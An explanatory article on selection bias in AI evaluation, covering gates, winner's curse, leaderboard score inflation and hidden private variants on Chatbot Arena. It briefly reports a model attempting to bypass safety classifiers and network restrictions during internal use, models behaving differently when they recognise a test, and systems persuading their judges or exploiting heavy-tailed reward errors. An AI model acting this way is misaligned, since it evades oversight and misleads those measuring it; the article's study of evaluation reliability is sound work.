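# Selection bias when AI systems are judged after evaluation or deployment

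## What is being judged and where selection enters

Selection bias is the error of treating selected cases as if nobody had selected them. It is a common risk in judging AI systems because most have already been through some selection before they are judged. The model at the top of a ranking is there because it outscored its rivals. A model on sale has usually passed its maker's safety tests, and users can complain about it only because the maker released it. Epidemiologists and social scientists have long known the problem, since hospital patients and people who volunteer for health studies differ from other people. The same reasoning applies to language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to the tests (evaluations or benchmarks) that developers and outsiders use to measure them.

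### From training to release

A developer saves copies, or snapshots, of a language model during training. It can test each snapshot and make variants by training the model further on other data or with other safeguards. A candidate is any snapshot or variant that the developer could have released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards.

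How the developer picks a snapshot matters more than how many there are. If it ships the one that scored highest, it has selected on the score, which can introduce bias. This step adds no bias if the developer would have shipped the last snapshot whatever the tests showed. Variants that the developer drops are harder to track. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card alongside each release, so a variant that is never released will ordinarily have no card of its own.

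The next step is a gate, which is any rule or decision that lets some candidates through and stops the rest. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then decides based on the "production release candidate" and the trend leading up to it. A fluke result on the last snapshot would stand out against that trend.

A model that passes a safety gate may still not go on sale. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, Miller (2024) imagines a team choosing between two models for deployment. One scores higher on a mathematics test and the other on two other tests, and the team has to decide whether those differences are meaningful. In practice, running costs and what customers want also affect the choice.

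After a model is released, usage logs, complaints and incident reports accumulate, and developers use them when they judge the next model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking's recent traffic, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. Those conversations existed only because OpenAI had released the earlier model.

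Selection also happens among the interactions of a single released model. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that human graders often see an interaction because it drew a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. Its simulation used people's satisfaction ratings of model responses and oversampled responses that users had rejected. With 5% of the responses labelled, the correlation between having a label and the outcome had a magnitude of only 0.029. The estimate of average satisfaction still remained biased as the sample grew, because more data reduces random error but not this kind of selection bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

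Part of the record can begin before public release. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 in internal use and found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. But models are also selected for internal use, so there is no such rate for a candidate that never reached that stage.

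### Quality, score, gate and outcome

A system's true quality, Q, is its average performance over all the cases one cares about. People observe only a score, S, from a finite test, where S = Q + error.

Miller defines the error precisely by treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test is meant to measure the model's average score over that population. A score can miss that average because the sampled questions happen to suit the model, or because the model, which picks its words partly at random, happens to give good answers. These errors average out to zero before anyone selects among the results. In Miller's fictional example, the standard error, roughly the typical size of the miss, is 0.7 percentage points on a test of 5,000 questions and about 3 points on one of 164. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for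 such comparisons, reports that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

D equals 1 for a candidate that passes the gate and 0 for one that does not. Y is a later outcome, such as a harmful incident or a year without one.

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to their effects. The main path here is Q → S → D, because quality raises the score and a higher score makes a system more likely to pass the gate. The error also has an arrow into S. D has other causes besides the score, notably the model's capability and its commercial value. Y depends on quality and on the circumstances of use, but it can be observed only when D = 1. There is no arrow between Q and the error because the error is assumed not to depend on quality. When Q is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a model is aligned (pursues the aims that its makers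 intend), the score becomes a pass or a fail and the error becomes a wrong verdict, but the arrows stay the same.

*The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) recommends that realistic diagrams of field studies on people always include a node for selection, like D in this graph, because the data contain only the selected cases. Anyone who analyses such data is therefore conditioning on selection (looking only at cases where it has happened), whether or not they mean to.

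### Confounders and colliders

How conditioning changes the data depends on the direction of the causal arrows. In an example from *Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2019), the season affects both whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either one wets the grass, which makes it slippery.

The season is a confounder, a common cause of both rain and sprinkler use. Over a whole year, the sprinkler runs mostly on days without rain, although neither affects the other. The link disappears among days within a single season.

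Wet grass is a collider, or common effect, of the sprinkler and rain. Within one season, the two are independent. Looking only at days when the grass was wet makes them dependent, because if the sprinkler was off on one of those days, it must have rained (leaving aside other sources of water). Learning only that the grass was slippery also makes them dependent, because slipperiness is a consequence of wetness.

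According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, bias can arise from failing to condition on a confounder or from conditioning on a collider. Controlling for more variables is therefore not always safer.

A single AI evaluation can involve both a confounder and a collider. Researchers who study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer sometimes keep only the correct answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats question difficulty as a confounder because it affects both whether the model relies on its reasoning and whether it has a shortcut to the answer. The paper treats correctness as a collider because either route can lead to a right answer. Keeping only right answers can therefore create an association between the two routes, even among equally hard questions.

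Authors differ on how much the term "selection bias" should cover. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, analyse it as conditioning on a collider. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* argues that a shared cause is sometimes enough to produce it. For example, if reviewers read mostly long legal queries and the model fails more often on those, the failure rate among reviewed queries will be higher than the rate across all traffic, even without a collider. The wider usage suits AI systems better because records of their use can be biased in either way.

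For scores, though, the relevant structure is the collider. Quality and error both affect S, just as a sprinkler and rain both wet the grass. Suppose that candidates have a true quality of either 70 or 80, that the test adds or subtracts 5 points, and that all four combinations are equally common. The scores are then 65, 75, 75 and 85. Across all four combinations, quality and error are independent. But among candidates that scored 75, quality determines error, because the weaker systems had good luck and the stronger ones had bad luck.

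If the gate is set at 75, three of the four candidates pass. The errors average zero across all four but +1.7 among those three. The weak candidate that passed did so only because its score overstated its quality. Selecting for positive errors also causes the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to exceed the winner's true quality. Someone who knows only that a model passed, and not its score, faces the same bias, because D is caused by S. Capability and commercial value also affect D, so they can be correlated with quality among released models even if they are not among all candidates.

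### Three questions about the same scores

Whether the surplus of luck does any harm depends on the question. A buyer wants to know how good this particular system is. A regulator inspecting a developer may care more about the procedure, and so want to know how good the resulting systems will be if the company keeps training, testing and choosing in this way. A researcher who wants to know what a training method tends to produce is asking about candidates in general, including those that were never released. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

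The four candidates show how much the answers can differ. The table lists the true answer to each question beside the average answer that each of three kinds of evidence would give. A fresh test has new questions, and its errors did not affect the choice.

| Question | True answer | Original scores of those that passed | Fresh test of those that passed | Original scores of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
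| How good is this system (the one that scored 85)? | 80 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| How good are the systems that the procedure delivers? | 76.7 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 75 |
| How good are candidates in general? | 75 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 75 |

The original scores of the candidates that passed are too high for every purpose. A fresh test corrects this for the single system and for the procedure, but it still overstates candidates in general by 1.7 points. The new scores are accurate, but the gate stopped a weak candidate, as intended, so the systems that passed are better than the average candidate. Publishing the original scores of all four candidates makes the average correct for candidates in general, but the top score of 85 is still 5 points too high.

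UK Biobank, a large health study, shows the same split. It invited about 9 million people and recruited some 500,000. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11% of participants smoked, against 19% of the general population. The 11% may be accurate for the participants, but it is wrong as an estimate for the general population. Munafò and colleagues stress the value of knowing which population a sample represents, and they warn against the common assumption that selection distorts only such percentages and not the relations between variables.

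Selection can also bias an average while leaving the results for each type of case correct. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) analyzes this problem for models that predict an outcome from a set of inputs. If those inputs account for everything that links selection to the outcome, the best possible model fitted to the selected data still predicts correctly in the full population, although its average performance will generally change. Similarly, if a company's support log overrepresents hard requests, the success rates for hard and easy requests could each be right while the overall rate is too low. Anyone who knows the true mix of requests can then calculate the correct overall rate.

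### Errors that need no selection

Scores also mislead for reasons other than selection. One way to identify these other errors is to imagine that the developer had only one candidate and would have published it regardless of its score. Any error that would remain is not selection bias.

Test contamination would remain. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so the score reflects memory as well as skill. The usual protection is a held-out test, whose results played no part in training or choosing the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, discloses that the company trained the model on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, and that the reported scores come from a semi-private set not used in training.

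Evaluation awareness would also remain. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, and its score then measures how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

A change of conditions between test and use would do the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical tools built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first asks for the patient's history and medications. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish the two tools.

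These errors often occur alongside selection. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats a changed population and selective labels, meaning outcomes that exist only for cases a decision allowed through, as separate problems that frequently coexist, as in tools that help doctors choose treatments. Selection can also make the other errors worse. If candidates differ in how much of the test leaked into their training data, or in how readily they recognise a test, a developer that picks the highest scorer will tend to pick one with a large leak or one that readily recognises tests.

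## Why the top-scoring system looks better than it is

To rank first, a system must beat the best score among its rivals. The more rivals it has, the more luck it usually needs. The winner's score includes this luck even if the test is fair to every entrant.

### Unbiased scores, biased maximum

Suppose that several systems take the same test and that system j scores S_j = Q_j + e_j. Each score is unbiased, meaning that the error e_j would average zero over many repetitions of the test with fresh tasks. Let W be whichever system scores highest in a given repetition, and let E stand for the average over all repetitions. Then

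E[S_W] ≥ max Q ≥ E[Q_W].

The first inequality holds because the top score is never lower than the truly best system's score, which averages max Q. The second holds because the winner cannot be better than the best system. The winner's average error, E[S_W] − E[Q_W], therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever another system has some chance of outscoring the best one.

This proof needs only the unbiasedness of the individual scores. The errors can be large or small, independent or correlated, and of any shape.

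### What the size of the bias depends on

If ten systems would each pass 70% of all tasks and each is tested on 500, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Luck therefore raises the winner's score to about 73.2% on average, which is 3.2 points, or about 16 tasks, too high.

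The usual error bars do not show this problem because they assume that someone picked the system before seeing the scores. In this example, a 95% confidence interval around the winner's score would contain its true pass rate only about 78% of the time.

Competing systems usually answer the same tasks, so it is unrealistic to assume that their errors are independent. If the test happens to contain many hard tasks, every system does worse. Each system's error has a part that all ten systems share and a separate part. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it cannot affect which system wins. It also averages zero across tests, so only the separate parts inflate the winning score. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the separate parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the inflation, to about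 1.6 points.

| Equally good systems | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation with independent errors (points) | Inflation with correlation 0.75 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Inflation in the top score grows quickly with the first few systems compared and slowly after that. Going from 10 systems to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10. Inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

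Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, traces the term to Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and mentions a paper with much the same analysis from a year later. Smith and Winkler studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They define "expected disappointment" as the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. In their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment is 0.85, as in the second row of the table. With 30 options, it is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

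Equal options are the worst case, because luck alone decides between them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error made the disappointment seem to fade too quickly as the spacing grew. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the original 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard deviations and 0.07 at three. On the 500-task test, one standard deviation is about 2 points, so leaders that really are 2 points apart can still have noticeably inflated scores.

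Among equally good systems, one that is measured less precisely is also more likely to rank first. Suppose one of the ten equal systems is new and has attempted only 100 of the tasks, so its standard error is 4.6 points instead of 2.05. If the errors are independent, it ranks first about 26% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of the other nine. When the new system ranks first, its score is about 5.5 points too high on average. It is just as likely to score unusually low, but that only moves it down the table. A leaderboard that mixes well-tested and barely tested systems will therefore put too many of the barely tested ones at the top, and their scores will be the least reliable.

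### Regressional Goodhart and the tails of the error

Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways this can happen, and called the case where the measure equals the goal plus noise "regressional Goodhart". The winner's curse is an example. "Regressional" refers to regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

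Regressional Goodhart can be mild. Suppose a system's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A system that scores 10 points above average will then be 5 points better than average, on average, and the other 5 points will be luck. For a system that scores 20 points above average, the split will be 10 and 10. The exaggeration grows with the score, but higher-scoring systems are still better on average.

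Whether this continues at very high scores depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal errors have light tails, so a very large error is far less likely than a moderately large one, and a very high score most likely comes from good quality combined with good luck. When errors have heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error, and quality hardly matters.

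The theorems for both cases assume that quality and error are independent and that quality has a finite mean. The light-tailed theorem also requires the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, to shrink to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If these conditions hold and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of systems that score above a bar rises without limit as the bar rises.

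The heavy-tailed theorem requires the error to be subexponential, which roughly means that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. (Formally, as t grows, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than t must approach twice the chance that one error exceeds t.) Lognormal and Pareto distributions are examples. Quality must also have a clearly lighter tail than the error, meaning that the chance that quality exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error does, must shrink faster than 1/t^p for some p above 1. Under these conditions, as the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the systems above it falls back to the average of all candidates.

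Selecting for high scores does no harm compared with picking at random. For any fixed amount of luck, a candidate needs quality above some level to clear a bar, so selection cannot lower average quality. But strong selection can do worse than moderate selection. Suppose that true quality among candidates has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 3, and that the test is exact except for a bug in the scoring program. The bug adds 20 points to the score of one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality. A developer that picks the top scorer of 100 candidates gets a system with an average quality of about 77. With 10,000 candidates, the average falls to about 74.5, although the best candidate is close to 82. This is because about ten of the 10,000 benefit from the bug, and the winner is the best of those ten. The error is not strictly heavy-tailed, because the bonus has an upper limit,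 but it has a similar effect over this range.

The same mathematics applies when developers train a model on an imperfect measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model to score highly with an automatic judge. They limit how much the model changes by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this penalty is enough to guarantee good outcomes if the judge's errors are independent and light-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get arbitrarily high scores while barely moving from the original, with no guarantee that their true quality is high.

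Independence between a test's errors and a system's quality is a strong assumption. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test measures very good and very bad systems exactly, but for those within one standard deviation of the mean it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the average quality of the systems that score above a bar never exceeds 1, however high the bar, because high scores come more often from middling systems with large positive errors than from excellent systems. Independence is also doubtful if a system can influence its judge. A human expert may rate ordinary proposals accurately and still misjudge one that is unusually good at persuading experts.

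The random error in a benchmark score from the choice of tasks is close to the benign case, because an average of several hundred results between 0 and 1 has a nearly normal error. Scoring bugs and leaked answers can produce much larger errors, and they matter more as the number of candidates grows.

### Inflation on public leaderboards

Systems on a real leaderboard differ in quality and share much of their error, so the formula for equal, independent systems would overstate the bias. In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias from task-by-task results on 14 benchmarks. They define the rank-induced bias at a position as the average difference between the score shown there and the true quality of whichever model occupies it. At first place, this is the winner's curse. Near the bottom, scores can be too low. The last of the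 ten equal systems above would score about 66.8% on average, although its true rate is 70%.

Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates the effect of luck by redrawing the data at random. It treats the full benchmark as if it were the truth and smaller random draws from it as if they were the test. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories, it works as follows:

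1. Arrange the results in a grid with one row per task and one column per model.
2. Draw m rows at random, putting each back before drawing the next. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, where N is the number of tasks. For 500 tasks, m is 268. Each row holds every model's result on that task, so the draw preserves the models' tendency to fail on the same tasks.
3. Score and rank all the models on the drawn rows.
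4. At each position, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
6. Multiply each average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
7. Subtract the result from the score at that position on the real leaderboard.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw a full 500 rows each time. Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score on the real benchmark, and an ordinary bootstrap treats the gap between their scores as a real difference in quality. The model that was lucky on the benchmark then wins too many of the draws, so the method underestimates how much luck was involved. Smaller draws are noisier, so small gaps have less effect on which model wins.

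In the February 2026 results, SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each combining a model with the software that lets it work on code. Two entries, both built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high, averaged over the two tied positions (the estimate for first place alone is 1.12). They estimate that the third-place score of 78.8% is 0.6 points too high. Subtracting these estimates leaves 78.3% and 78.2%, which reduces the lead from 0.4 points to 0.1.

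The 1.12-point inflation is about 0.6 standard errors, roughly what two equally good systems with independent errors would produce. It is this small despite the leaderboard's 173 entries because most of them are too weak to win by luck, and those that could win tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The draws also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry in 26.4%. For each model, Xu and colleagues report the range of positions that covers at least the central 80% of its results across the draws. They put models in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one position. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of the draws.

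| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjusted (%) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
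| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the adjustments for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They exceed 1 point on seven benchmarks, and the leading tier has more than one model on 12. The two largest adjustments are on the LiveBench and airline tests, which have only 50 tasks each. Adjustments can also differ between tests of the same size. The retail and telecom tests each have 114 tasks and seven models, but the retail winner loses 2.2 points and the telecom winner only 0.2. The telecom leader is well ahead of its rivals, and a score near 100% leaves less room for random error.

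Claims of progress often rest on differences of this size. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the inflation Xu and colleagues estimate for the current leaders. The comparison is rough because each earlier record was also the best of many noisy scores, so some of the inflation cancels out when one record is subtracted from the next. Still, beating the record by half a point is weak evidence that the new system is better.

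### How far to trust the adjustment

Xu and colleagues checked their method by randomly splitting each benchmark into two halves, 200 times. They used one half as the leaderboard and the other as a fresh test of the chosen models. Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. The error before adjustment would be smaller on the full leaderboards, because half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of the whole. On SWE-bench Verified the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but on LiveBench's instruction-following test it fell only from 7.83 to 3.22. On the airline test the method overcorrected, subtracting 5.94 points for an error of 4.35.

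They also simulated 100 leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true pass rates. The winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before adjustment and 0.21 points too high afterwards. Adjusting with an ordinary bootstrap instead left it 0.46 points too high. The typical error in a single winner's score (its root mean square) fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the adjustment corrects only for average luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than that.

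The mathematical guarantee rests on three main assumptions: the pool of models is fixed, the tasks are independent draws from one population, and the models fall into exact tiers, with equal true quality within each tier and a definite gap between tiers. Xu and colleagues describe the tiers as an idealisation of models too close to tell apart. The guarantee also applies to very large benchmarks, where m is a tiny share of N. At 500 tasks, m is 54% of N, so the split tests and simulations are better evidence than the proof for how well the method works at this size.

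Real tasks are not fully independent, since issues from the same repository have much in common. When Xu and colleagues let such tasks vary together, the first-place adjustment on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 models to 4. On the telecom test the adjustment rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though that test has only three groups of tasks. Smaller draws (lower m) also gave larger first-place adjustments on every benchmark, up to 1.91 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the published figures are at the low end of the range they tried.

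The method can also subtract too much when the winner is clearly better. In a simulation of two models with true pass rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the real inflation is less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts about 0.18.

These figures account only for luck in which tasks are on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of answers from each model, so they could not measure how much scores would change if the models answered again. Their adjustment also does not account for contamination or for unpublished variants that a developer tested before choosing which one to submit.

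### Choosing the top scorer anyway

Selection bias means the winner's score tends to overstate how well it will perform, but this does not by itself make the winner a bad choice. If every score has a normally distributed error with the same spread, and nothing else distinguishes the systems, the ranking is still the best available guide and the highest scorer is still the best bet, even if all the scores are misleading.

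A second simulation by Xu and colleagues separates the inflation in the winner's score from the loss caused by picking the worse model. Two models with true pass rates of 50.0% and 50.5% each attempt 500 tasks. The winning score averages 51.51%, which is 1.23 points above the winner's average true pass rate of 50.28%. The worse model wins 43.4% of the time, but its true pass rate is only half a point lower, so picking the winner loses an average of 0.22 points compared with always picking the better model. In the example of ten equal systems, the winner's score is 3.2 points too high, but picking the winner loses nothing.

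The inflation does affect decisions that compare the winner with something outside the ranking. Suppose a company's current system has passed 72% of tasks over years of use. The winner of the ten equal systems will score about 73.2% on average, so the company may well switch to a system that actually passes 70%. A buyer deciding whether a higher score is worth a higher price can make a similar mistake, as can a regulator that requires a minimum score.

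The ranking is unreliable when some scores are noisier than others, as with the newcomer that had attempted only 100 tasks. One remedy is to pull each score toward the average before ranking, moving the noisiest scores furthest. When the leading tier has 13 models, a buyer can reasonably choose among them by price or speed, since the benchmark gives little reason to prefer the top one.

When scoring errors are rare but very large, an exceptional score can be a reason to expect lower quality. In the scoring-bug example, about ten of the 10,000 candidates would have scores near 90, and almost all the others would score below 82. A developer that noticed the gap, set those ten aside and chose the top scorer among the rest would get a system with a true quality of about 82, instead of 74.5.

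## Unpublished variants and repeated use of the same test

Estimating the inflation on a public leaderboard requires the results of every entrant, but a developer can also compare variants in private and submit only the best one. On the 500-task test described earlier, the average inflation was about 1 point for the best of two equally good systems with independent errors and about 5 points for the best of 100. In either case, if the other results are hidden, readers see only one model with one score. They don't know how many variants there were or how similar they were, so they cannot tell how much to subtract.

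### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. This gives model i a 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)) chance of beating model j, where β_i and β_j are the two models' strengths. On the published scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, excluding ties.

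*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers tested many anonymous variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they preferred. The researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

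They also simulated the gain from choosing the best of several variants whose scores vary around 1,200. In their summary of findings, they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but in the body of the paper they report about 50 points for 20. These gains imply standard deviations among the variants of roughly 65 and 27 points, respectively.

In their live experiments, which used real votes, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. Those versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

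The 95% confidence intervals extended roughly 20 to 30 points on either side of each score. The gap between the identical copies is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If the average of the two scores is the best estimate of the model's strength, publishing only the higher one would overstate that strength by about 8 points. The gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes a real difference in how much visitors liked them.

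### The operators' reply and later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed both the size of the effect and the claim of favouritism. It argued that the simulated gain depended entirely on the spread that Singh and colleagues had assumed, and put the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. This does not answer the objection, because a developer that may keep the higher of two noisy scores gains from noise alone.

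A rough calculation supports the operators' position on the size of this gain. With evenly matched opponents of known strength, 3,000 votes per model give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. Both figures are well below 100, but on a crowded leaderboard 22 points can move a model up several places.

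*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note on the simulation, separates this noise from real differences between variants and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is right for a buyer who will get the chosen model. It does not help someone comparing developers' methods, because a developer that enters ten variants can outrank a developer that enters only one but has better models on average.

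The buyer also needs to receive the same model that was scored. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was customised for human preference. They added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, published a policy on unreleased models before the dispute. In their reply, the operators cite it to answer the charge that their policy was unstated, but they also promise to say explicitly in future that every developer may test multiple variants. LMArena (2025) did so in September 2025. The new policy also marks an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the tag was introduced on September 18. Arena's *Live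 and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets developers list a score shortly before release if they confirm in writing that the public model will be identical.

A score based only on votes cast after release is free of this bias. If the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the bias. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's policy, still allows several private variants. Arena shares their results only with the developer, so readers cannot tell how many variants were discarded. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time.

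### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, avoid guessing the number of hidden variants. They ask how many a developer could have tried before its published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence. The answer depends on how closely the variants' scores move together, so they calculate a curve rather than a single number:

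1. Take the published lead, M, which is the submitted model's score minus the rival's. If the developer tried k variants and submitted the top scorer, M is the largest of k leads.
2. Suppose that none of the variants is truly better than the rival. A large lead is then most likely if all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so use that as the worst case.
3. Scale the scores so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ_w be the correlation between any two variants' scores and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The standard error of a single lead is then √(2(1 − ρ_b)).
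4. Split the error in each lead into a part G that all the variants share and a part of its own. The chance that the largest lead exceeds m is

   Pr(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k].

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For a given G, the kth power is the chance that all k leads stay below m. E averages over G.
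5. Replace m with the published lead and find the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%. Repeat for other values of ρ_w.

For example, a lead might survive up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. It would not survive 27 at a correlation of 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tried.

The next table shows how large a lead must be to survive a correction for 27 variants when ρ_b is 0.5. The last column gives the number of independent tries that would require the same lead.

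| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |

Variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, and the luck they share cannot affect which one scores highest. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.86, the part of the error specific to each variant has a standard deviation only 37% as large as the whole error's. As a result, 27 variants can amount to only about five independent tries.

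The guarantee depends on the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. If a developer tests 26 near-copies and one very different model, the average correlation is high, but the different model still gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation to use

Nobody outside the company can measure the correlation among its hidden variants, so Yang and Chen measured the correlation within families of related models that were public or that they had trained themselves. One family was five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They tested these variants on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems.

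When Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying gives each benchmark equal weight, regardless of length. GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average of the two benchmarks, because a shorter test has a noisier score. The correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these by each benchmark's share of the variation gives about 0.45, close to the 0.46 that Yang and Chen report for the score that determines the ranking.

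Using the pooled correlation of 0.90 would make the correction far too small, because 27 variants would count as fewer than five independent tries. At a correlation of 0.46, they count as about 17.

The correlation of 0.46 depends on what the test is supposed to represent. It applies if the 57 MMLU subjects are fixed and only the questions within them could have been different. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects as a sample and redrew whole subjects at a time, the correlation rose to 0.92. For example, variants that share a weakness in law all do worse when the draw contains more law questions.

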